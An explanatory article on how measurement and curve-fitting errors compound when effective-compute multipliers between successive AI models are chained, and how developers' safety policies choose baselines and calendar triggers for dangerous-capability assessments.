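# Error accumulation in chained effective-compute comparisons between AI model generations

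## What effective compute is and how chains of comparisons arise

Effective compute measures an AI model's strength as the amount of training computation that a fixed older training method would need to match its performance. It grows when a developer uses more computation for training or uses the same computation more efficiently. Researchers use effective compute to measure progress, and some AI companies have written it into safety policies that determine when a new model needs a fresh assessment for dangerous capabilities.

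Effective compute is mostly useful as a ratio, such as "six times the effective compute of the last model". This ratio is easiest to estimate between neighbouring models. A ratio spanning several generations often has to be calculated by multiplying the ratios between neighbouring models, each of which is an estimate with its own error.

### Training compute, loss and the scaling law

Training a language model means adjusting its parameters, a very large set of numbers, until the model predicts text well. Training compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), meaning additions and multiplications of decimal numbers, that this takes. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses the standard approximation C ≈ 6ND, where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the model is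 trained on. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

Loss is the usual score for how well the model predicts. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so lower is better. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in eight has a loss of ln 8, or about 2.08. Developers often quote perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power of the loss (8 in this case) and carries the same information. OpenAI's chief scientist argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) for making perplexity a common metric across AI companies. Perplexity covers only pretraining, the first stage of training. Anthropic's chief science officer points out in *Measuring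 model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that pretraining loss does not depend on the later stage of reinforcement learning, which teaches models skills such as solving science problems and writing code.

For a fixed training method, loss falls with compute in a regular way, which researchers call a scaling law:

L = E + A·C^(−a)

L is the loss and C is the training compute. E is the irreducible loss, which no amount of training can remove because text is partly unpredictable. The remainder, L − E, is the reducible loss. The scaling exponent a determines how fast it shrinks as compute grows, and the constant A sets its overall size.

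This formula is a condensed form of a law that Hoffmann and colleagues proposed in 2022, which Ho and colleagues use as their starting point. The full law has one term for parameters (N) and another for data (D). With the constants relettered, it is L = E + P·N^(−α) + Q·D^(−β). The short form follows if the developer always divides compute (C) between parameters and data to minimize loss. Both terms then shrink as the same power of C, with a = αβ/(α + β), so they can be combined into one.

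Because the exponent a is small, reducing the loss takes a large increase in compute. If a is 0.15, for example, halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/0.15) times the compute, or about 100 times as much.

### From a loss to a multiplier

The scaling law also works backwards. Take the curve of the older training method, insert the loss that the new model reached, and solve for C:

effective compute = (A / (L − E))^(1/a)

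The ratio of two models' effective compute is the multiplier. The constant A drops out of it:

multiplier = ((L₁ − E) / (L₂ − E))^(1/a)

Here L₁ is the loss of the earlier model and L₂ that of the later one.

Suppose a developer trains a new model with 3 times the FLOP of the old one, using a method that is twice as efficient, so that it reaches any given loss with half the FLOP. The multiplier is 3 × 2 = 6. On a curve with a = 0.15, a sixfold increase lowers the reducible loss by about 24 percent, say from 0.500 to 0.382. Someone who knew only those two losses and the curve could work back to the 6 without knowing how much of it came from extra computation. The neat split into 3 and 2 does assume that the new method is twice as efficient at every scale, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025)

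 reports that measured efficiency gains depend strongly on the scale of compute and on the reference point.

An effective-compute comparison can measure models by loss, a test set or an index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines scores from 38 benchmarks into a single capability number for each of 179 models. It then assumes that, for a fixed training method, capability rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute. If k is the slope of that line, a capability difference of Δ is equivalent to multiplying training compute by e^(Δ/k).

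### Where the idea comes from

An early definition of effective compute comes from *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), by Hernandez and Brown of OpenAI. They measured how much compute later networks needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. To match it, a network had to reach 79.1 percent accuracy on ImageNet images, where an answer counted as right if the correct label was among the network's top five guesses. By 2019, the most efficient network needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet.

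Hernandez and Brown estimated the growth in effective compute by multiplying two factors. The compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, and efficiency improved 25-fold over the same years, which gives a factor of 7.5 million. They explained the product by asking how much compute it would have taken to scale up the models of 2012 to the capabilities of 2018 if a developer could add parameters, data and some tuning, but "nothing more clever than that". They called this part of their paper more speculative than the rest. They also thought 25 was probably too low, because a test at AlexNet's level leaves out the advances that made new capabilities possible.

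Davidson and three co-authors carried the idea over to techniques that improve a model after its initial training, such as teaching it to use a web browser. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, call their quantity the compute-equivalent gain. They define it in four steps:

1. Measure the performance of a model with training compute C, without the technique.
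2. Measure its performance with the technique.
3. Estimate the training compute C′ that would reach the second level of performance without the technique.
4. Divide C′ by C.

One case that Davidson and colleagues examine is Toolformer, a small model with access to a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on several benchmarks, although GPT-3 used about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain on those benchmarks was equivalent to a more than 20-fold increase in compute. This figure is a lower bound because they relied on published results and could not train the intermediate models. They also note that the gain is relative to a model family, and that gains from techniques and from scale may combine in complicated ways.

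### Why a count of FLOP is not enough

FLOP are much easier to count than effective compute is to estimate, and a developer knows its own FLOP count fairly exactly. That count would be enough if training methods didn't change. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training compute for the most compute-intensive models grows about fivefold a year, while algorithmic efficiency improves roughly two- to sixfold a year. At the upper end of that range, better methods contribute more than extra computation. Ho and colleagues' benchmark index also gives an estimate of about sixfold a year for algorithmic efficiency, though their range runs from 1 to 50.

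OpenAI had historically raised training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered GPT generation. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), however, GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5 and still outperformed it on many useful tasks, because OpenAI had focused on the later stages of training. Ranking the two models by training FLOP would have put them in the wrong order for those tasks.

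The gap has since appeared in pretraining too. The AI company Magic reported in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it had matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, with about 50 times fewer FLOP. In a post covered by 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the company's 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP each.

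### Links, chains and logarithms

Any estimate of effective compute compares a new model with a reference model, and the most convenient reference is the model the developer trained or released immediately before. Its training data, code and test results are at hand, and the people who produced them probably still remember what they did. An older model may be out of service, and the company may no longer use its training method.

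Hernandez and Brown compared networks going back to 2012, mostly using modern re-implementations of the old ones. They believed that their version of AlexNet started from better initial settings than the original. Their version was thus slightly better than the real one, which made the later gains look smaller.

Tests also distinguish between models only within a limited range of ability. Ho and colleagues observe that the first GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is much stronger. Two recent models would both come close to full marks on the older WinoGrande test. A test that separates neighbouring models well may therefore be useless for comparing models five generations apart.

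Some developers can directly compare models that are further apart in time. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analyse the losses of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, all measured on one fixed dataset from OpenAI's own code. Using a single dataset removes the need to link models through tests shared by neighbours, but converting the losses into effective compute still requires a scaling curve for a reference method.

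A link is a comparison between two models that gives one multiplier, and a chain is a series of links whose multipliers are multiplied together. If model B has 3 times the effective compute of model A, C has 2.5 times that of B, and D has 4 times that of C, then D has 3 × 2.5 × 4 = 30 times the effective compute of A. If the multipliers are exact and all use the same measure, the values for B and C cancel because each appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator.

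Logarithms make a chain easier to handle, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Hernandez and Brown's networks form a chain of five links, each a multiplier found by dividing a network's efficiency by that of the one before. These multipliers measure only improvements in methods, because the level of performance stays fixed.

| Comparison | Multiplier | Logarithm (base 10) |
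|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to GoogLeNet | 4.3 | 0.633 |
| GoogLeNet to MobileNet v1 | 2.56 | 0.408 |
| MobileNet v1 to ShuffleNet v1 | 1.91 | 0.281 |
| ShuffleNet v1 to ShuffleNet v2 | 1.19 | 0.076 |
| ShuffleNet v2 to EfficientNet-b0 | 1.76 | 0.246 |
| Whole span | 44 | 1.643 |

The multipliers in the first five rows multiply to 44, and their logarithms add up to 1.643, apart from rounding. This is expected because Hernandez and Brown measured every network against AlexNet's accuracy, and the links come from dividing those totals. A developer that has compared each model only with its predecessor has the links but still needs to find the total.

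Researchers often state effective compute as a logarithm, in orders of magnitude (factors of ten). *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, a post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, puts recent progress at around 15-fold a year, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) also uses logarithms, treating progress as the growth rate of log compute plus the growth rate of log algorithmic efficiency.

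Errors also become additive. A multiplier that is 10 percent too high adds 0.041 to the sum of base-10 logarithms, whatever its true value or position in the chain. Errors compound in the same way when researchers multiply growth factors rather than comparisons between models. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) multiply yearly gains of 1.5 from better hardware, 2.5 from investment and 3 from algorithms to get 11.25, which they round down to 10. They warn that the uncertainty in the three factors compounds, so the true rate could be significantly larger or smaller. A chain of model comparisons adds another uncertain factor with each generation it spans.

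## Which earlier model a safety rule compares against

A developer's safety policy can determine the length of a chain by setting which earlier model a new one is compared against. A full assessment for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, takes experts weeks, so developers have looked for rules about when a new model needs one. Several have required an assessment once effective compute has grown by some multiple, such as 4. Such a rule is unclear unless the policy also names a baseline, the earlier model from which growth is measured.

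### Three possible baselines

Let E(n) be the effective compute of a developer's nth model and T the trigger. There are three obvious choices of baseline:

- The predecessor, model n−1. An assessment is due if E(n) / E(n−1) is at least T.
- The last assessed model, which is the most recent one to go through a full assessment. If that was model a, an assessment is due if E(n) / E(a) is at least T. The baseline moves forward with every assessment.
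- A fixed reference model, which never changes. If that is model 0, the relevant ratio is E(n) / E(0). Every later model would exceed a single threshold once one model had passed it, so the rule needs a ladder of thresholds: T, T², T³ and so on. An assessment is due when a model passes a rung that no earlier model had reached.

Suppose a developer has fully assessed model 0 and then trains three more models, each with exactly 3 times the effective compute of the one before. The trigger is a 4-fold increase in effective compute.

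| Model | Effective compute (model 0 = 1) | Multiple of predecessor | Multiple of last assessed model | Highest rung passed on the fixed ladder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | none |
| 2 | 9 | 3 | 9 (assess) | 4 (assess) |
| 3 | 27 | 3 | 3 | 16 (assess) |

When each model is compared with its predecessor, the trigger never fires, although effective compute has grown 27-fold over three releases. After ten such models it would have grown 59,049-fold, still without an assessment. The outcome also depends on how the developer divides up its progress, because a single release with 27 times the effective compute of model 0 would set off the trigger. Frequent releases are enough to keep it from firing, even if the developer isn't trying to evade the rule.

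If the baseline is the last assessed model, model 2 triggers an assessment and becomes the new baseline. Under this rule, an unassessed model always has less than 4 times the effective compute of the last assessed one. The model that triggers an assessment can be well above 4 times, however. Model 2 is at 9 times the baseline because model 1 reached only 3 times, which was below the threshold, and the next step tripled effective compute again. A developer that also checks models during training can catch model 2 when it reaches 4 times the baseline.

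The fixed ladder triggers assessments at models 2 and 3. It gives the same guarantee, because any unassessed model lies between the same two rungs as an assessed one and so is less than 4 times as strong. But it can require more assessments, since even a small step from 3.9 to 4.1 crosses a rung.

The numbers in this example are exact, so better measurement would not fix the predecessor rule. Measurement error is a separate problem, and it can cause a rule with a well-chosen baseline to fail too. Naming the last assessed model as the baseline specifies which ratio matters but not how to estimate it, and the developer may well multiply the estimated ratios between successive models. Suppose the next two models after the last assessed one each have 2.1 times the effective compute of the model before. The second then has 4.41 times the effective compute of the last assessed model, which is enough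 to require an assessment. If each ratio is estimated 10 percent too low, at 1.89, the product is 3.57 and no assessment is triggered.

The choice of baseline also determines how many links in the chain can contribute errors. A rule that compares each model with its predecessor uses only one link, so errors don't accumulate, but it also doesn't count the growth over several generations that it should catch. If the baseline is the last assessed model, the chain restarts after each assessment. If it is a fixed reference model, the chain gets longer with each generation, unless the developer can compare new models with the reference directly.

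### Anthropic's 4-times trigger

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 19 September 2023, committed the company to testing for dangerous capabilities after "every 4x jump in effective compute", including jumps in the middle of a training run. Anthropic would also test every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and in the tools that models use. The policy defined effective compute, roughly, as the computation a model would have needed if pretraining and fine-tuning techniques had stayed the same. In practice, Anthropic would track how capabilities scaled, for example by measuring loss on a test set.

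The 2023 text does not specify which earlier model to compare against. Anthropic wrote of testing at "defined, regular intervals" and called the factor of 4 its evaluation interval, which only makes sense if the increase is measured from the last evaluation. However, "jump" could also mean a jump from the preceding model. The definition of effective compute has a similar gap, because it excludes improvements in technique without giving a date from which to exclude them.

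Anthropic combined the interval with a safety buffer. It aimed to design tests that would trigger a warning at one-sixth of the effective compute at which real concern begins. A model just short of the warning level could then grow 4-fold before the next test and still be below the level of concern. The buffer is 1.5 times the interval, so it fails if true growth is more than 1.5 times the estimate. The actual room for error was smaller, because Anthropic also wanted the buffer to cover training that continued during evaluations.

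The buffer was hard to establish. On a web page that records changes to the policy, also titled *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that it had not explicitly designed its evaluations in one domain to establish the 6-fold margin. It could not predict the size of a buffer with confidence using its techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It judged the risk to be minimal at the time.

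In version 2.0, from October 2024, Anthropic dropped the 6-fold buffer and settled the question of the baseline. A preliminary assessment would establish whether a model was "notably more capable" than "the last model that underwent a comprehensive assessment". Either of two conditions was enough:

1. The model performed notably better on automated tests in areas relevant to the risks, which Anthropic defined as 4 times or more in effective compute.
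2. Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other methods for drawing out a model's capabilities had accumulated.

The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, could also order a comprehensive assessment at their discretion. A model that met neither condition needed no further testing. In the 3-times example, Anthropic would have had to assess model 2.

Version 2.0 also redefined effective compute. A K-fold increase meant a performance improvement equivalent to scaling up the baseline model's training compute by a factor of K. The baseline model changes with every comprehensive assessment, so this differs from measuring against one fixed older training method. Multipliers from before and after an assessment are therefore in different units, and anyone who multiplies them to cover a longer span assumes the units are the same.

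Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pretraining on a weighted mix of datasets relevant to dangerous capabilities, such as coding and science, but called this "an open research question" and said it might replace the metric with a similar one. The trigger had no margin of error, so an estimate of 3.9 had the same consequence as an estimate of 1.5. However, if an assessment put a model just below a capability threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further training to less than the usual 4-fold increase until stronger safeguards were in place.

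Anthropic kept the trigger and its baseline through two revisions in 2025. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which remained in force until February 2026, also used effective compute for a different decision. Once a model required the stricter security measures of the ASL-3 Security Standard, Anthropic would not train another model of comparable or greater capability until those measures were in place. The policy defined "comparable or greater" as 1 times or more in effective compute, measured against the model that had required the stricter measures. A threshold of 1 leaves no margin for error, so an estimate that is a few percent too low could let the training of an equally capable model continue.

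### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of May 2024 had a similar rule with different numbers. The company aimed to evaluate its models after every 6-fold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The framework did not specify which earlier model the 6-fold increase was measured from. In the 3-times example, measuring from the last assessed model would trigger an assessment at model 2, but measuring from the predecessor would never trigger one.

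In the first version of its *Preparedness Framework* (December 2023), OpenAI planned to run evaluations as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in capability, including whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough. It also didn't specify the baseline model. This is less serious with OpenAI's lower trigger, because each 3-fold step in the example would exceed it whatever the baseline. But three 1.9-fold steps would still multiply effective compute by almost 6.9 without any single step doubling it.

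Google DeepMind and OpenAI both later dropped the numbers. In February 2025, Google DeepMind switched to regularly evaluating its most powerful models, plus any that might show an exceptional increase in capability over previous models. That September, it tied risk assessments to the first external release of a new frontier model and to later versions with meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance. OpenAI's April 2025 revision covers every frontier model it plans to release, along with AI agents that substantially advance the frontier of capability, even if only its own staff use them. Assessing each major release makes the rules depend less on a multiplier, but the developer still has to judge what counts as a material or substantial improvement, and over which earlier system.

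### What Anthropic's 2026 versions kept

Anthropic removed the 4-times trigger when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Under version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report, such as August's *Risk Report* (2026), covers all models publicly available on a given date and certain internal ones.

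Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model it determines is "significantly more capable" than all models whose risks it has already publicly analysed. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks than all of those models, either from automated research or from AI systems acting against their developers' intentions in high-stakes settings.

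The baseline is therefore still a set of models that Anthropic has already analysed. The new model has to exceed all of them, so it is in effect compared with the strongest. Small steps can't add up to a large one without triggering an analysis, as they can when each model is compared only with its predecessor, as long as Anthropic compares against the last published analysis each time. But the rule doesn't define "significantly" with a number, so outsiders can no longer check whether a given multiplier should have led to an analysis, though Anthropic is also no longer bound to a figure that it didn't know how to measure well.

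Effective compute still appears in a footnote to another part of the policy, a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. The threshold can be met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. In the footnote's example, normal progress is a 3-fold increase in compute and a 3-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency a year, for a 9-fold "effective scaleup". Twice that rate is an 81-fold scaleup, because two years' normal growth happens in one. A developer that estimates the earlier rate by comparing successive models will need to chain several comparisons to cover three generations, so accumulated errors could still affect whether it believes it has crossed the threshold.

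| Policy | Growth trigger | Baseline | Calendar trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | 4 times | Not named; the last evaluation by implication | 3 months |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | More than 2 times | Not named | Testing as often as needed |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | 6 times | Not named | 3 months of fine-tuning progress |
| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | 4 times | Last comprehensively assessed model | 6 months of fine-tuning and similar improvements |
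| Anthropic, July 2026 | "Significantly more capable" | All models with a public risk analysis | Risk Report every 3 to 6 months |

None of these policies uses a fixed reference model to decide when an assessment is due. The closest alternative is a recent proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, which Kaplan describes and partly supports. AI companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and each would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. Such a limit is a point on a fixed scale, so a company can check a new model against it without multiplying a chain of comparisons. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

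### Reference models in the EU Code of Practice

The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI, 2025) is a voluntary way for companies to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter lets a company skip some steps for a "similarly safe or safer" model, one that compares well with a "safe reference model". The company need not publish a summary of its risk report on such a model. It can also do without outside evaluators if the model is "already proven comparably safe", in the wording of the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). The chapter doesn't use effective compute as a trigger.

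A talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, *The EU Code of Practice*, illustrates the idea with Anthropic's model names. If a company trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together and can show that Opus is safe, it can rely on that work for Sonnet, as long as it applies similar safeguards.

A company could fully assess model A, declare B similar to A, then declare C similar to B, and so on. If each model is 5 percent stronger than the one before, the tenth after A is 63 percent stronger than A, even though each comparison looked harmless. Whether the Code allows this depends on whether B may serve as a reference model without a full assessment of its own.

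A model that skipped the full safety process because it was compared with an earlier model generally may not serve as the reference for a later one. According to a wiki article on the EU's code, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the reference model must have "already been shown to comply with the Code". Appendix 2.1 of the Code requires that the reference model has completed the full process of risk assessment and mitigation, with an acceptable result, and that the EU's AI Office has received the report on it. If model B skipped that process because it was compared with model A, the company has to compare model C with A, so the chain never has more than one comparison.

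Models already on the market when the EU published the chapter in July 2025 can serve as reference models without having gone through the Code's process, provided that the company knows enough about them and has no other reason to think their risks unacceptable. This exception matters less as time passes, because a model cannot count as similarly safe if it scores materially higher on benchmarks than its reference model. A model from early 2025 is therefore of little use as a reference for a much stronger one.

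The Code's rule is thus close to a last-assessed baseline with a trigger only slightly above 1. The glossary defines "model" in comparisons as a single version, so a company can't compare a new model with a whole family and pick whichever member suits it best.

### How a calendar trigger limits the damage

A calendar trigger makes an assessment due after a set time, whatever the multiplier. Anthropic introduced its version because it had no metric for the combined effect of better fine-tuning, prompting and similar methods. The trigger also guards against a wrong multiplier, because it doesn't depend on an estimate and an error in one period doesn't carry over into the next.

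If effective compute grows by a steady factor of g each year and the developer assesses its latest model every t years, effective compute grows by a factor of g^t between assessments. At 15-fold a year, the recent pace according to Redwood Research, that is about 2-fold in three months and 3.9-fold in six. At that pace, a six-month schedule triggers assessments about as often as a perfectly measured 4-fold threshold.

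If the developer's estimates are half the true values, the 4-times trigger is met only when true growth reaches 8-fold, which takes about nine months at this pace. The six-month limit comes first, after 3.9-fold growth, so the bad estimate does little harm.

Requiring an assessment every six months would partly fix even the predecessor rule. Suppose models 1, 2 and 3 of the earlier example come out four, eight and twelve months after the assessment of model 0. The developer then has to assess model 1 at six months and model 3 at twelve. Model 2 still goes four months without an assessment, but it is only 3 times as strong as model 1, and the 27-fold growth no longer goes unassessed.

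In October 2024, Anthropic extended the interval between assessments from three months to six because it had found that the shorter interval forced its teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over thorough ones and better methods, and because it had finished one round three days late. But doubling the interval squares the growth that can occur between assessments, from 2-fold to 3.9-fold.

A fixed time interval likewise becomes a weaker safeguard when progress speeds up. In the example from Anthropic's 2026 footnote, growth rises from 9-fold to 81-fold a year, so growth over six months rises from 3-fold to 9-fold. A fixed interval also doesn't limit how much stronger one model can be than the last, since a single training run can produce a large jump partway through the interval.

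Under the 2026 policy, a Risk Report may describe the situation as of a date up to 30 days before its publication, so a model released just after that date could wait about seven months for the next report. A growth rate of 15-fold a year gives nearly 5-fold growth over seven months, and a rate of 81-fold a year gives 13-fold growth. Anthropic also publishes a system card with each new model, and a significantly more capable model needs its own risk analysis straight away. However, Anthropic still has to compare a model with earlier ones to know that it is significantly more capable.

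## How fitting error enters a single multiplier

Even a single comparison between two neighbouring models can be badly wrong. The two measured losses contain errors, and so does the scaling curve, because the developer fits it to other training runs. Converting the losses into a multiplier enlarges all of these errors.

### Errors in the measured losses

For an older model with loss L_old and a newer one with loss L_new, the multiplier k is

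k = ((L_old − E) / (L_new − E))^(1/a)

where E is again the irreducible loss and a the scaling exponent. Taking logarithms turns the power into a factor:

ln k = (1/a) × [ln(L_old − E) − ln(L_new − E)]

A small percentage error in either reducible loss therefore changes k by roughly 1/a times that percentage. Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 paper on the Chinchilla model reported exponents of 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data, which combine to give a = 0.154. A 1 percent error in reducible loss then changes k by about 7 percent. The experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gave a lower value of a, 0.093, at which the same error changes k by about 11 percent.

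These percentages refer to the reducible loss, but a developer measures the total loss, which is much larger. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.00 and the irreducible loss is 1.69, so the reducible loss is 0.31. A 1 percent error in the total loss is 0.02, or 6.5 percent of the reducible loss. With a = 0.154, that changes the multiplier by about 50 percent.

Overestimating the newer model's loss is a safety risk because it makes k too low, which can make a model appear to be below a trigger it has passed. Overestimating the older model's loss makes k too high and may cause an unnecessary assessment.

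Until 2026, Anthropic used a 4-fold increase in effective compute as a trigger for a comprehensive assessment. With an exponent a = 0.093, that increase multiplies the reducible loss by 4^(−0.093) = 0.879, a fall of 12 percent. If the older model's reducible loss was 0.30, the developer has to detect a drop of 0.036 in a total loss of about 2. A 2 percent error in the ratio of the two reducible losses changes k by a factor of 1.02^(1/0.093), or about 1.24. The estimate of k could then be anything from 3.2 to just under 5, so the error could determine whether an assessment was required. A larger exponent makes the measurement easier. With a = 0.154, a 4-fold increase lowers the reducible loss by 19 percent, and the same error gives a range of 3.5 to 4.5.

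### Errors in the fitted curve

Now suppose that the losses are exact and E is right, but the developer uses an exponent â when the true one is a. Substituting into the formula gives

ln k̂ = (a/â) × ln k

where k̂ is the estimated multiplier. The error in ln k is proportional to ln k itself, so it hardly affects a small step but badly distorts a large one. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted the Chinchilla law, and their exponents give a = 0.178 instead of 0.154. If 0.178 is correct and a developer uses 0.154, a true multiplier of 1.1 comes out as 1.12, a true 4 as 5.0 and a true 30 as 51. An exponent that is too low exaggerates growth, and one that is too high hides it.

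A mistake in the irreducible loss works differently. Differentiating ln k with respect to E gives

d(ln k)/dE = (1/a) × (L_old − L_new) / ((L_old − E)(L_new − E))

This expression is positive whenever the newer model is better, so setting E too high inflates the multiplier. Both reducible losses appear in its denominator, so the effect grows as the models approach the irreducible loss. Besiroglu and colleagues put the standard error of their E at 0.03. The table shows how an error of that size changes the estimate of a true multiplier of 4 when a = 0.154.

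| Older model's reducible loss | Estimate if E is 0.03 too low | Estimate if E is 0.03 too high |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| 0.3 | 3.5 | 4.8 |
| 0.1 | 2.8 | 8.0 |

An error in E that barely changes the multiplier for a weak model can double it for a strong one. The problem gets worse as models improve, unless developers also estimate E more precisely.

Developers rarely misestimate E without also misestimating a, because they estimate both from the same runs. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) notes that uncertainty about the irreducible loss is coupled to uncertainty about the curve's slope and overall size. A higher E leaves less reducible loss, which then has to fall faster, so the fitted exponent rises. In *Fault-tolerant foundation models* (2026), fixing E at 1.85 instead of 1.55 mainly rescaled one exponent, to about 0.3, and didn't meaningfully change the other coefficients.

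Leaving E out of the fit is an extreme case of the same trade-off. Strictly, only the reducible loss follows a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes, and the total loss curves away from that line as it nears E, although Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, gives the usual description of a scaling law as a straight line. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) compares fits with and without an irreducible loss for six Pythia models, all trained on 300 billion tokens. Dropping the term changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two and the mean squared error of the fit by almost a factor of ten. Subtracting E first and then fitting a straight line requires an extremely accurate value of E, which researchers often don't have until they've fitted the whole curve.

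Omitting E doesn't always do harm, however. In their study of 231 language models, Ho and colleagues mostly left it out because they couldn't estimate it reliably from their data, and found that this made no practical difference to their estimates of how fast algorithms improve. The exponent probably absorbed much of the error. Other sources of uncertainty were still large. The study's estimate was that better algorithms double effective compute every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of about 5 to 14 months, or a yearly multiplier of 1.8 to 5.3.

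### Three versions of the Chinchilla law

Besiroglu and colleagues, at the research group Epoch AI, didn't have the data behind the Chinchilla law, so they recovered 245 training runs from a plot in the Chinchilla paper. They read each run's loss from the colour of its dot, to within about 0.01. They excluded five outliers from their main fit, all runs with very little training data for the size of the model.

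The published law fitted these runs poorly for two reasons. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term of the reducible loss by about 13 percent for a model trained on 100 billion tokens. Their fitting program had also stopped before it found the constants that minimize the total error, because they had given it the average error per run, which is smaller than the sum.

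The same fault made the published law look far more certain than it was. Hoffmann and colleagues reported an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that sets how quickly model size should grow with compute. Besiroglu and colleagues' interval was about 50 times as wide. They calculated that an interval as narrow as the published one would require about 600,000 training runs, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues had probably used fewer than 500. Anyone who used the published interval to estimate the error in a multiplier would have thought this source of error negligible.

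The effect of fitting error on a multiplier depends on where the models lie on the loss curve. The table shows k for two equal drops in loss, calculated from the constants of three fits, assuming that each model splits its compute optimally between parameters and data.

| Fit | E | a | k for a fall from 3.00 to 2.90 | k for a fall from 2.10 to 2.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 1.69 | 0.155 | 1.67 | 6.2 |
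| Besiroglu and colleagues, without outliers | 1.82 | 0.178 | 1.64 | 11.6 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, with outliers | 1.89 | 0.196 | 1.62 | about 27 |

The plot covers losses from 2 to 5. The three fits almost agree at a loss of around 3, but at a loss of 2 the largest multiplier is more than four times the smallest. The first row contains a known mistake, but the other two differ only in whether the fit includes five of the 245 runs. A new frontier model usually has a lower loss than earlier models, so developers most need the curve at low losses, where these fits disagree most.

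The table also shows that errors in E and a partly offset each other. From the first row to the second, the higher E alone would raise the multiplier for the lower pair of losses from 6.2 to about 17, but the higher exponent brings it down to 11.6. Adding the two errors as if they were independent would therefore overstate the uncertainty, and varying the exponent alone would move the multiplier in the wrong direction.

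Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, tested how the Chinchilla findings respond to various perturbations and concluded that the guidance on dividing compute between model size and data is robust. That division doesn't depend on E, the law's irreducible loss, but a multiplier between two strong models depends heavily on it. The law can therefore be reliable for planning a training run but unreliable for converting losses into effective compute.

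### Errors in the reference runs

A well-fitted curve will still be wrong if the training runs behind it were flawed. The best-studied case is a disagreement between two scaling laws. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues reported that the best model size grows as C^0.88, where C is training compute. The later Chinchilla law, from Hoffmann and colleagues, has it growing as C^0.5. Given ten times the compute, a developer would make its model 7.6 times as large under the older law and 3.2 times as large under the newer one.

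Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, traced the gap by reproducing the older result and correcting it one step at a time. They analysed more than 900 training runs of models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. On one of their two datasets, the exponent fell from 0.835 to 0.706 when they counted the computation in the model's last layer, which the older method ignored. It fell to 0.602 when they shortened the warmup, the opening phase in which the learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) rises gradually. Hoffmann and colleagues had attributed the gap to the way the learning rate falls later in training, but correcting this lowered the exponent only to 0.571. Finally, choosing the learning rate, the batch size and one other optimizer setting separately for each model size gave 0.497, even with no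 fall in the learning rate.

The fit showed little statistical noise despite this error. The uncorrected exponent had a 95 percent interval of 0.82 to 0.85, and the fitted line explained 99.9 percent of the variation. A developer could have repeated the experiment many times and got much the same wrong answer.

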